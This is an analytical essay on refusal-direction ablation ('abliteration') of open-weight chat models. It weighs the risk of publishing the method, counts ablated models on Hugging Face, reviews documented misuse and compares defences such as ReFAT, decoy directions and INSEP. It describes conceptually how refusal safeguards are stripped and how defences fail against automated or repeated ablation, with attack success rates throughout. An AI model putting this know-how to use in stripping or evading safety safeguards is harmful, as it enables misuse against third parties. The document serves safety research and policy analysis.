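Ablation should be easier than fine-tuning because it only requires running the model and then doing a subtraction. Fine-tuning requires preparing examples, choosing how long and how hard to train, and noticing when the result has gone wrong. It also takes more memory than running a model, because training has to keep track of how each adjustable number should change. According to Volkov, training a 65-billion-parameter model without shortcuts takes more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, about the combined memory of ten data-centre GPUs. By 2023, shortcuts had reduced this to a single GPU, but somebody still had to learn to use them.

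The authors made the method even easier to use by publishing a notebook with a working demonstration. *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* repeated the experiment on a small model and found that the notebook "made the process fairly straightforward to reproduce". Without it, the method might have been less inviting. One commenter on the April post, who had worked on the same problem earlier, recalled that reducing refusals was easy but removing them completely was hard until one got the details right. Ablation therefore required less skill from its users largely because the authors had already worked out those details and published them with the idea.

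Fine-tuning was also convenient in some ways. Many people already knew how to do it, since it is the normal way to adapt an open model, and Qi and colleagues had published code for their experiments. Ablation also didn't make things easier for people who only download models. Volkov points out that the changes from fine-tuning fit into a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. Ablation was more convenient for the people who make uncensored models, and everyone else benefited only to the extent that more of those models appeared.

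### Would a careful engineer use it?

Readers of the April post argued about this comparison within days, mostly because they wanted to know whether interpretability had produced anything useful. One was "pretty skeptical that this technique is what you end up using" if you want the best way to remove refusals, and thought careful fine-tuning would work better. Another replied that fine-tuning can be a nuisance and expensive, while ablation is quick and easy, and asked for evidence that fine-tuning was better, but nobody provided any.

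Nanda conceded more than either of them had asked. He did not think that ablation was a qualitative improvement on fine-tuning, and he wanted "more actual benchmarking before we claim that it's cheaper too confidently". *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* had discussed the cost in its ethics section without that caution. Nanda speculated that ablation might work better where memory or compute was very limited. He was content to have found something "a bit worse than fine tuning", because it still showed that interpretability could accomplish a practical task.

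Volkov's results suggest that the sceptic was about half right. An engineer with data and experience had little to gain from ablation in 2024 and might have lost a few percentage points of compliance by using it. But the sceptic's argument is about the best method for experts, while the risk from publishing depends on non-experts, who will use whatever is easiest. A method that works less well for experts can therefore still become the popular one. Nanda later wrote that this had happened, and that he did not know why people preferred ablation to "just finetuning".

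### The dispute over who was first

Some commenters raised a much closer precedent than fine-tuning. Dan Hendrycks posted a message from Andy Zou, his co-author on an October 2023 paper about representation engineering, which means using directions to read and change the concepts inside a model. Zou wrote that one section of the paper "shows exactly this". He also pointed to a demonstration in the paper's code repository where adding a direction for harmlessness made a model answer a request it should have refused.

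Arditi and colleagues replied that they had read the section closely and that it only described making a model refuse more. They had not known about the demonstration, which covered a single request on a single model. When they had tried pushing the model away from refusal at particular layers, they could not get it to comply reliably and still write coherent text. Removing the direction altogether worked. Zou thought this was a minor variation. In his view, bypassing refusal only required reversing the sign, and removing a direction was a special case of a general operation that his paper had already covered. He brought up plagiarism, but granted that standards for a blog post are looser.

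Other readers mostly sided with Arditi and colleagues on the substance and with Zou on the missing citation. One reader had published an early version of the idea and said that version had damaged the model's writing too much to be useful. The same reader said the April post's new contributions were a more complete removal, tests on many models, and a way to make the change permanent in the weights. The authors apologised for leaving out the earlier work and added it. Nanda agreed that it was highly relevant, and Hendrycks said that covering it fairly would settle the matter.

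The participants were arguing about credit, but the more the April post contributed, the more it could help attackers. If Zou was right, a way of removing refusals without training had already been public for six months, and the post added little to what attackers had. If the authors were right, they had turned a trick that worked on one request into a method that worked on model after model, which is just the improvement an attacker would want.

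On the evidence in the thread, Arditi and colleagues had the better case on novelty, so their publication did add something. Zou's precedent does little to reduce what it added. Arditi and colleagues were specialists who had studied the relevant section of Zou's paper, and they still did not know about the demonstration in its repository. A hobbyist looking for an uncensored model was unlikely to find it. A precedent lowers the marginal risk of a new publication only if the people who might misuse the method could have found the precedent and made it work.

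The method seems to have been close to being found anyway. Nanda recalled that he already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to a single direction, and several groups were working on refusal in this way. If another group would have published a working version by the end of 2024, the April post only made the attack available some months earlier. That would make the harm smaller, and the scientific benefit too.

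### Models with no public base version

Finally, the authors pointed out that the base models were public too. An attacker would still have had to turn one into an assistant. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 1,000 examples were enough to teach a base model to follow instructions. That is ten times as many as it took to strip the safeguards from a chat model, but the examples can be harmless and are easy to find. Starting from a base model was therefore possible in 2024, but it took longer.

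Starting from a base model is not possible for some later models. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 only in their finished form, with refusal training included, so anyone who wants an uncensored gpt-oss has to start from a model that refuses. Even a public base version would have been a poorer substitute than Llama 2's was, because the gpt-oss models learned to reason at length in training after the base stage.

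The case for publishing then depends on fine-tuning alone. As long as fine-tuning works on a model, ablation gives nobody a new ability. But developers have been looking for ways to make harmful fine-tuning fail, and Lermen and colleagues discuss several early proposals. Suppose one of them succeeds, and a developer releases a model that resists harmful fine-tuning, has no public base version and still relies on a refusal direction that anyone can subtract. Ablation would then be the easiest way to remove the model's refusals, and perhaps the only one. It would add a great deal to what people could do with that model, even though it added almost nothing to what they could do with Llama 2.

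## Forecasting who would use it, and checking the forecast

Fine-tuning could already do nearly everything ablation did to 2024 models, so the risk of publishing depended mostly on how many people would take up the easier method. By January 2026, Nanda had commented on the April post to describe what he had expected.

Nanda recalled that the team had discussed the risk "somewhat" and that he had thought publishing was "clearly fine". It was already well known that fine-tuning could cheaply jailbreak a model, so he expected anyone who really cared to do that. With an open model, only one person has to do it, because they can upload the altered copy for everyone else.

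He then admitted he had been wrong, because "there was real demand". He guessed that people adopted ablation because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others had written good software and tutorials for it. He thought this mattered most to hobbyists with little computing power. By his count, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names, and three had more than 100,000 downloads.

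But Nanda still believed that jailbroken open models would have been available anyway and that the paper had made no big difference. He had hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards of open models are, and thought it probably had, but didn't know whether anything had changed as a result. Overall, he guessed that none of these effects was very significant and that the paper's influence on research outweighed them.

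So Nanda gave up the claim that people who cared would simply fine-tune, but kept the claim that uncensored models would have existed anyway. Counts of ablated models can test the first claim, but they are much weaker evidence about the second, which depends on what would have happened if nobody had published the method.

### How many ablated models there are

Hobbyists took up the method quickly. *Abliterating Refusal and Code LLMs* (2024), a community article on Hugging Face, reported that a simple search of the site on 26 July 2024, three months after the April post, found about 500 ablated models. At the end of May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

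Three larger studies cover uncensored models of every kind. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models on Hugging Face derive from one another and from known datasets, and used these links to infer which models lack safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site by keyword. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs also searched by keyword, then used a language model to sort the results. All these counts differ in what they include.

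| Source | Date of count | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Abliterating Refusal and Code LLMs* | July 2024 | Search results for ablated models | About 500 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, whatever the reason | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages with keywords that suggest weakened safeguards | 8,608 |
| Nanda's comment | By January 2026 | Models with "abliterated" in the name | About 5,000 |
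| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models, and compressed copies of them | 3,471 and 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Ablated models | Over 6,000 |

The differences come mainly from copying. After someone uploads an uncensored model, other people post compressed copies under their own names, so a single edit can show up as several models. Compressing a model means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, and Nanda's count of 5,000 probably includes many such copies.

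Lin and colleagues also included models that had never learned to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, an unaltered base model. Seven of their ten most downloaded models came straight from the original developers. The largest download figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people want models with refusals removed.

Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which also matches models trained for storytelling, whose refusals may not have been removed. The 10a Labs figures rely on a language model's sorting, but the firm did not check that sorting against human judgement or measure how often it was wrong.

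The forecast about demand was still wrong. Even the smallest figure, 500 models in three months, is far more than one would expect if nearly everyone who cared was content with fine-tuning.

Ablation did not replace fine-tuning at once, however. Lin and colleagues sorted their models by the method the makers reported and found 1,620 trained or fine-tuned models and 548 ablated ones. Another 744 were merges, which combine the weights of several models, and most of the rest were compressed copies. Fine-tuned models thus outnumbered ablated ones by about three to one in July 2025, although the fine-tuned total included models from before the April post.

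Less than a year later, the order had reversed. NPR cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that ablated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those made by any other method. 10a Labs found that one automatic ablation program had produced more than half of the new originals in early 2026. The comparison is rough because the 10a Labs data don't show how 21 per cent of the originals were made.

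### Why one uploader can be enough

One uploader can supply everybody only if the upload is a reasonably good uncensored copy of the particular model people want, it appears reasonably soon, and the hosting site leaves it up.

Most of this was already happening before April 2024. Sokhansanj dates the first rapid growth in uncensored models to the middle of 2023, around the release of Llama 2, with another wave after Mistral's release that autumn. Lin and colleagues found 42 new models without safeguards in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Criminals were already using such models by January 2024, when *Malla*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, described malicious chatbots built on Pygmalion-13B and an uncensored version of Llama 2, both of which anyone could download from Hugging Face.

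A few accounts also meet most of the demand. Sokhansanj found 1,303 accounts offering uncensored models, but five of them received 60.6 per cent of the downloads and twenty received 85.8 per cent. According to 10a Labs, three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

Hosting sites have done little to interrupt this. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, Hugging Face had marked only 16.5 per cent as unsuitable for some audiences. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many other uncensored models. Removal may not achieve much. One of the three big copying accounts disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected its data, but copies of that account's models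 still circulate elsewhere.

For popular models, then, there is good evidence that one uploader can supply everybody. But the argument has to hold for each model separately, and it is weaker for models that few people care about. With an easier method, uploaders can modify more of these models. 10a Labs describes one account that used the automatic program on models from 72 families in 79 days. Most of these may not interest anyone who means harm, but a person looking for an uncensored version of an unusual model is now more likely to find one.

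The same reasoning applies to software, which the forecast overlooked. Lin and colleagues identified 548 ablated models. The makers named the script they had used for 180 of them, and they named only six scripts in total. A handful of programmers had turned the paper into tools that people could use without understanding it. Anyone predicting how widely a method will be used therefore has to consider who might build a tool from it, as well as who might read the paper and try it.

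The phrase "anyone who actually cared" also poorly describes some of these people's motives. The developer of the automatic program told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say, and that this stifles intellectual life. Someone with that view may build a removal tool on principle, without wanting an answer to any particular harmful question. Some of the interest was also commercial. 10a Labs reports that a company that sells access to AI models commissioned an uncensored one from a well-known hobbyist, who used both fine-tuning and ablation, and that other people then posted 73 compressed copies.

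### What happened when ablation became automatic

The automatic program provides the best test of the forecast. Its developer released it in late 2025, and the first models made with it appeared that November. Removing refusals had until then required some knowledge of how a language model works inside, according to 10a Labs, but the program does the whole job for its user.

People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The total number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. If the 640 includes everyone who had appeared since January 2024, about 29 new producers arrived each month before the release and about 92 each month after it.

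The program made removing refusals easier but gave nobody a new ability, since ablation had been public for a year and a half and fine-tuning for longer. Output still almost quadrupled, which would be unlikely if everyone who cared had already been removing refusals. The program's users were also more likely to continue past their first model. Just under half stopped after one, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used fine-tuning methods.

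However, the program cannot explain the whole increase. It accounted for 55.5 per cent of the originals in November and 54 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. At that share, about 185 of the average 338 models a month would have come from the program and about 150 from everything else, and 150 is already well above 89. Either other methods were also becoming more popular, or some makers used the program without mentioning it.

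The average of 89 could also be misleading, because it covers 22 months in which the field was growing. If output was already well above 89 by October 2025, the jump was smaller than it looks. Sokhansanj's data are slight evidence against this, since they show growth slowing in the summer of 2025, probably because developers were releasing fewer notable new models. A burst of popular releases that winter could have raised the figures again even without the program. There is no comparison group, such as models the program could not handle, to separate the program's effect from that of new releases.

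The way models were counted may also have exaggerated the change. Many users of the program label their models with its name, so a keyword search finds them easily, but it can miss a fine-tuned model with an ordinary name.

Even after allowing for all this, a large part of the rise probably came from people who had been put off by the effort. The April post likely had a similar effect when it made removing refusals easier than it had been with fine-tuning. That effect may have been smaller, because users of the researchers' notebook still needed to know some programming, so it probably saved them less effort than the automatic program did later.

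### From models to applications

Uncensored models can only do harm if people use them, so 10a Labs also looked for software built on them. It found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 each month by late 2025.

This growth began to speed up in the middle of 2025, several months before the automatic program appeared. 10a Labs attributes it to Ollama, software that lets people download models from a library and run them on their own computers. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14 per cent mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Application developers seem to have responded much more to how easily they could run an uncensored model than to how many there were.

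One family of models, made largely by fine-tuning, powers 499 of the applications, or 30 per cent. The most prolific producer of uncensored models, whose output is mostly ablated, accounts for only 109. This supports Nanda's view that people would have had uncensored models without his paper. But those 109 applications have 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars given to all the applications, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. Ablated models may therefore matter more in the projects that people notice.

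10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the absence of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. In an earlier and smaller search, Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review the GitHub projects by hand. The reviewers classed only 14 of 229 applications, or 6 per cent, as built for malicious services, even though they counted erotic role-play as malicious. Most of the others appeared to have harmless purposes. The malicious share depends heavily on how "malicious" is defined. The applications average seven stars each, so many of them probably have hardly any users.

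Makers advertise their models mostly for sex and fiction. Lin and colleagues matched the labels and descriptions of their 11,598 models against a list of uses, allowing more than one use per model. They found 3,446 models for explicit role-play and 2,369 for explicit storytelling, but only 413 for offensive cybersecurity, less than 4 per cent of the total. If most of the people who took up ablation wanted erotica, the average harm per new user was small. But users aren't limited to the advertised uses, and a general-purpose model can write a scam as easily as a story.

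Downloads are also a poor measure of users. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face does not publish how many people made these downloads, and someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day may download it each time. Compressed copies made up 47.5 per cent of the model pages but only 10.1 per cent of the downloads, so the thousands of copies in the 10a Labs count are also a poor guide to use.

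### Documented misuse

The strongest evidence against publishing would be a serious crime that somebody could not have committed without an ablated model. No reported case comes close to showing such a crime.

NPR reports that users of X said they had made pornography with ablated models. It also reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States, and that someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls received a recommendation for the automatic program. These cases show an interest in misuse, but it is unclear from the chat-room claim how the model was made, and none of the cases establishes that anyone was harmed.

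When researchers have identified the model behind a harmful service, it has usually not been an ablated one. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running on open models without safeguards, including 37 for explicit role-play and 10 for hacking or malicious code. The three models that most of these sites used were all made by fine-tuning or merging. One paid role-play service had over 14,000 active users and had reportedly offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse. It ran on two fine-tuned models from the family that also powers 30 per cent of the applications in the 10a Labs data.

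Terrorism is the gravest concern. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation Hadley directs, has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI was used as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley does not connect these cases to ablated models.

Hadley expects terrorists to adopt ablated models. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued earlier in 2026 that AI would make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, partly because they prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion about the danger, because an ablated model on a private computer is all of those things and nobody can monitor it. This is a reasonable argument about the future, but it applies equally to a fine-tuned model, and Hadley calls fine-tuning the cheapest way to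 remove safeguards.

Criminals and terrorists can also get help from models that nobody has altered. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained "viable" attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes an uncensored chatbot sold openly to cybercriminals. It turned out to be jailbroken access to Grok, a closed model, so its operators didn't need open weights.

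Altered open models have certainly done harm in image generation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This harm doesn't involve refusal ablation of chat models, and it is easier to observe because images circulate and the police can seize and examine them. A conversation with a chat model on someone's own computer leaves no record with any company, and a scam email rarely reveals which model wrote it, if any did. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that ablated chat models have caused little harm.

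### The world without the paper

Nanda's remaining claim is that jailbroken open models would have been available anyway. The evidence is strong if this means that people could still have found an uncensored version of a popular model. They were already doing so before April 2024, and fine-tuned versions work at least as well as ablated ones. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of 12 models for each method. The fine-tuned models answered 77.6 per cent of the requests without refusing, and the ablated models 68.0 per cent. GPT-4o rated their answers almost equally harmful, at 4.43 and 4.32 out of 5.

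Without the paper, the uncensored models might not have been as good. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them, and some of the most compliant had been ablated and then fine-tuned. Their makers would have had only fine-tuning without the paper. The gain from using both methods may be small, since a merged model did best, but neither method simply replaces the other.

The paper's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. If no one else would ever have discovered the method, everything that followed from it counts toward that effect, including the automatic program. If another group would soon have published it anyway, which seems more likely, only the head start of a few months counts. And if the paper had reported the finding without a working demonstration, hobbyists might have needed longer to make it usable. The totals on Hugging Face are compatible with all three scenarios.

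Those totals measure the wrong thing in any case, because once a model has one good uncensored copy, the hundredth adds almost nothing to what people can do. A better measure would be the time between each chat model's release and its first working uncensored copy, before and after April 2024, along with the method used to make that copy. If the wait was short before the April post and stayed about the same afterwards, the post had little effect on availability. If uncensored copies of less popular models had taken months to appear, or had never appeared, and then began to appear within days, the effect was considerable.

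Arditi and colleagues could have done the first half of that comparison before they published. They could have searched Hugging Face for uncensored copies of each of the 13 chat models they had tested and checked when those copies had appeared. They could also have asked a few of the people who made such copies what had held them back. This would have taken a day or two. They would probably have confirmed that uncensored versions of the best-known models were easy to get, and they might have found the hobbyists who were waiting for an easier method.

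## Counting what defenders gained

Arditi and colleagues hoped in April 2024 that their finding would lead to more robust safeguards. By November 2026, researchers had proposed at least eight defences specifically against refusal ablation. Most largely stop the original attack, but they do worse against attackers who adapt, and on their own they give almost no protection against fine-tuning.

### When publication favours the defence

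Publishing an attack can also help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether it helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote after OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments apply to AI.

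How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Highly skilled attackers might have made the discovery themselves, and unskilled ones can't apply it. Publication therefore most helps people in between, who can apply a result but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing code extends the zone to less capable people. The hobbyists who took up abliteration are in it, while people who already knew how to fine-tune refusals away gained much less.

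An author might also discount the harm because another group was about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

How much defenders gain from a publication depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it, whether an effective fix exists, and whether that fix can reach everyone exposed. The April post added little as a warning because the fine-tuning studies had already provided one. It helped defenders by identifying a specific weakness they could train against.

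Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This was mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Refusal ablation instead exploits a weakness in a computer file, and they regard digital systems as the easiest to fix. With open models, however, it is hard to get the fix to the people who matter.

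### Why nobody can patch a downloaded model

Software makers can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs install it automatically. An open model can't be updated this way, because it runs from the user's own disk without contacting the developer.

Even a working update channel would not help much. People generally want to patch their own software because the flaw puts them at risk. With an open model, the person who would have to replace the old weights is the one who wants the harmful answers, and the risk falls on other people.

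Shevlane and Dafoe describe a closer parallel in door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, which was expensive, but building owners at least had a reason to do it.

A defence has to be in the model before anyone downloads it, because an attacker who has the unprotected original can ablate that instead. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) says this of its own method, and *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) assumes that the attacker has no unprotected copy. The second paper suggests that websites could harden models before passing them on. This might protect a new variant that nobody has shared yet, but it would not protect Llama 3, because many people already have its original weights.

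Researchers have tested these defences on models whose undefended versions were already public, so the results show only what a developer could do for the next model.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

The earliest of these defences, ReFAT, appeared five months after the April post, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). Adversarial training means attacking a model during training so that it learns to behave well under attack. ReFAT removes the refusal direction from the model's activity on some harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT measures it again every four steps.

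On Llama 3 8B, this cut the attack success rate of ablation from 53.3 to 10.4 per cent. The rate fell from 85.6 to 21.1 per cent on Mistral 7B and from 92.8 to 18.8 per cent on Gemma 7B. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the same examples without removing the direction, ablation still succeeded 50.8 per cent of the time. The improvement therefore came from training with the direction removed rather than from the examples alone. General ability hardly changed. The Llama model's score on the MMLU exam went from 65.9 to 65.2.

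Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made the simulated attack less predictable. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and points in the text. It also starts some of the model's replies with a harmful opening and trains the model to break off and refuse. They measured the direction once, before training, because updating it during training gave unstable directions. They report that the method cut attack success by about 95 per cent across four model families and six kinds of attack, a figure that covers prompt attacks as well as ablation.

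In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. At each training step, ART tries ablation at every layer and finds the layer where it damages safety most. It then adjusts the weights so that the model ablated at that layer becomes worse at producing harmful answers. The training therefore targets the copy an attacker would end up with as well as the one the developer releases.

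ART lowered the success rate of ablation on Gemma 3 1B from 93 to 49 per cent. The model also refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a starting point that developers can combine with other safeguards.

### Spreading the signal out, or hiding it

Ablation works because one measurement captures most of what produces a refusal. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected this was partly because refusals are so alike. Llama 2, for example, refuses very different requests with almost the same short apology. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then explain why. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 of these and 5,711 ordinary exchanges.

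After ablation, the original models refused 13.6 to 20.7 per cent of harmful requests, while the retrained ones refused 90.9 to 96.7 per cent. Ablation also did more damage to the retrained models. For example, the retrained Llama 2 gave coherent answers only 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the ordinary ablated model. This fits the idea that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. However, the attack removed only one direction. The longer refusals also have a drawback, since a user who asks about phishing must first read a paragraph on how email spoofing works.

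Several defences from 2026 leave refusal largely unchanged and instead disrupt the comparison an attacker uses to find the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues repurpose a few little-used neurons to add a large, irrelevant signal whenever a request looks harmful. The comparison then picks up mostly this decoy, so the attacker removes it and leaves most of the refusal mechanism intact. On Llama 3 8B, ablation succeeded on 85.1 per cent of harmful requests before the change and 1.8 per cent after it. The rate stayed below 10 per cent on models from all six families they tested. Applying the defence takes about two minutes on one GPU.

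*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a similar trick, which distorts the signal at the layer where an attacker would measure it and restores it at the next layer so that the rest of the model works normally. The test used a program that automatically searches for the most effective ablation. Averaged across four models, the lowest refusal rate the search could reach rose from 16.25 per cent to 71.75 per cent.

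Truong's method replaces the refusal signal with random stand-ins and adjusts the later layers to process them. It helped a little on Llama 3 8B. On Gemma 2 9B it weakened the attack but did not stop it, and the model's score on a school mathematics test dropped from 56 to 34 per cent, which few developers would accept.

The newest defence, INSEP, tries to leave the attacker nothing useful to measure. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, start from a measure of how well the refusal direction separates the two kinds of request:

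separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² ÷ (harmful variance + harmless variance)

Suppose harmful requests average 3 along the direction, harmless ones average 0, and both groups have a variance of 1. The separability is 9 ÷ 2, or 4.5. If training moves the averages to 1 and 0.5, the separability falls to 0.25 ÷ 2, or 0.125, and the two groups mostly overlap. The training program repeatedly picks the requests that are still easiest to tell apart and pushes them together. It also trains the model to keep refusing whatever it refused before, so refusal has to depend on something the attacker's comparison misses.

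Brugere and colleagues scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5 7B after ordinary ablation, the score was 0.801 without a defence and 0.052 with INSEP. Against the automatic search, it was 0.847 without a defence and 0.171 with INSEP.

### What happened in other researchers' tests

People who invent a defence also choose the attacks they test it on. Brugere and colleagues reviewed the earlier defences against ablation and found that none had been tested against more than one ablation attack. Two comparisons from the autumn of 2026 were more demanding.

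Muhamed and colleagues tested several defences on Llama 3 8B, including circuit breakers and RepBend, which change how a model represents harmful content more generally. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered after ordinary ablation and after the best of 200 attempts by an automatic ablation program. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, such as how to kill a computer process, that the model answered before any attack.

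| Defence | Ordinary ablation (%) | Automatic program (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 95.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 98.4 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 91.6 |

ReFAT passed its inventors' test but failed almost completely against a program that takes no expertise to use. It also made the model refuse four in ten harmless requests, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported that their own version answered 97.6 per cent of such requests. The two papers used different test questions and possibly different copies of the model, so ReFAT may not explain the whole gap.

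The best result against the automatic program came from RepBend, which does not depend on the refusal direction, so defenders could have protected this model well without the 2024 finding. But the general methods were inconsistent on other models. Ablation still succeeded 77.6 per cent of the time on Qwen3 8B with circuit breakers and 81 per cent of the time on Mistral 7B with RepBend. With decoys, it succeeded 8 per cent of the time or less on both models.

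Attackers can also repeat the process, measuring and removing whatever refusal signal remains after each round. Over eight rounds, the attack's highest success rate was 58 per cent against RepBend, 60 against ReFAT, 65 against a version of the decoys built to resist such attacks, and 75 against circuit breakers. Muhamed and colleagues say repeated removal remains a problem for every defence they tested.

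Brugere and colleagues retrained seven defences, including their own, on eight models and attacked each in five ways. They also checked whether the protected models still gave coherent and direct answers, because a broken model can look safe. Truong's defence scored only 0.041 for harm on Qwen2.5 7B after ordinary ablation, but barely half of the model's answers were coherent. On a score combining safety and usefulness, INSEP averaged 0.799 over the eight models, compared with 0.556 for ART and 0.469 for no defence. ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight.

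This comparison favours INSEP in some ways. INSEP's inventors designed the score, ran the rival methods at their published settings, and estimated the direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. When they tuned the rivals too, some improved a great deal. They did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction on the protected model. INSEP may well be the best defence so far, but nobody outside the team has yet reported trying to break it.

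### Fine-tuning still gets through

Some researchers had been working on the older problem of harmful fine-tuning. TAR, one of the best-known safeguards, simulates such attacks in training so that refusals survive them. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get past such safeguards without fine-tuning.

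The researchers tested five of these defences on Llama 3.1 8B, and ablation worked against all five. With SEAM, the model answered 2 per cent of harmful requests from one test set before ablation and 73 per cent after it. TAR held up better, at 5 per cent before and 26 per cent after. These figures overstate how well the attack works, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful reply. When the researchers used a single version, which they had chosen in advance using other requests, the rates after ablation were 58 per cent for SEAM and only 6 per cent for TAR.

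Kuo and colleagues then combined TAR with ART to defend against both fine-tuning and ablation. Fine-tuning still succeeded 43 per cent of the time, down from about 77 per cent on the unprotected model, and ablation 67 per cent, down from about 99 per cent. ART alone had cut the success of ablation by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. The combination covers both attacks better than either safeguard alone, but anyone who can try again will get through. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68 to 47.

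The defences against ablation do no better when the attacker trains the model instead. Brugere and colleagues ran 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on a small Llama 3.2 model with each of their seven defences, which did not include TAR. Afterwards, the unprotected model scored 0.727 for harm, compared with 0.717 for INSEP, 0.762 for ART and 0.769 for ReFAT. No defence differed from the unprotected model by more than 0.07. They left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it did not distinguish between the defences.

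Defenders can have gained only a limited amount on open models, because even a perfect defence against ablation would only put attackers back where they were on 26 April 2024, when they had to fine-tune. That would still help against hobbyists who find fine-tuning too much trouble. But these are the people who gained most from publication, so the defence would largely undo a harm that publication had caused, and it would do so years late and only on new models.

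Kuo and colleagues argue that refusal training does not remove the harmful information a model learns in its first stage of training, so an attacker only needs to find some way to get it out. They think robust safety for open models will require removing that information, and the discovery of the refusal direction does little to help with that.

### Gains that do not depend on open weights

The finding also helps defend against jailbreaks that anyone can type into a prompt. Yu and colleagues studied four methods of writing prompts that get models to answer harmful requests, from handwritten tricks to automatic searches for strange strings of text. All four shifted the model's internal activity away from refusal along roughly the same direction that ablation removes. When the researchers restored the refusal signal to its usual level, the attacks mostly stopped working, which suggests that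 very different jailbreaks rely on the same weakness.

ReFAT lowered the success rate of one automatic prompt attack from 63.5 to 16.6 per cent on Mistral 7B, and from 27.1 to 13.3 per cent on Llama 3 8B. Prompts that pushed the model into Italian or slang could still get through. But a company that runs its own model can put such a defence in place for every customer at once, and the customers have no unprotected copy to go back to.

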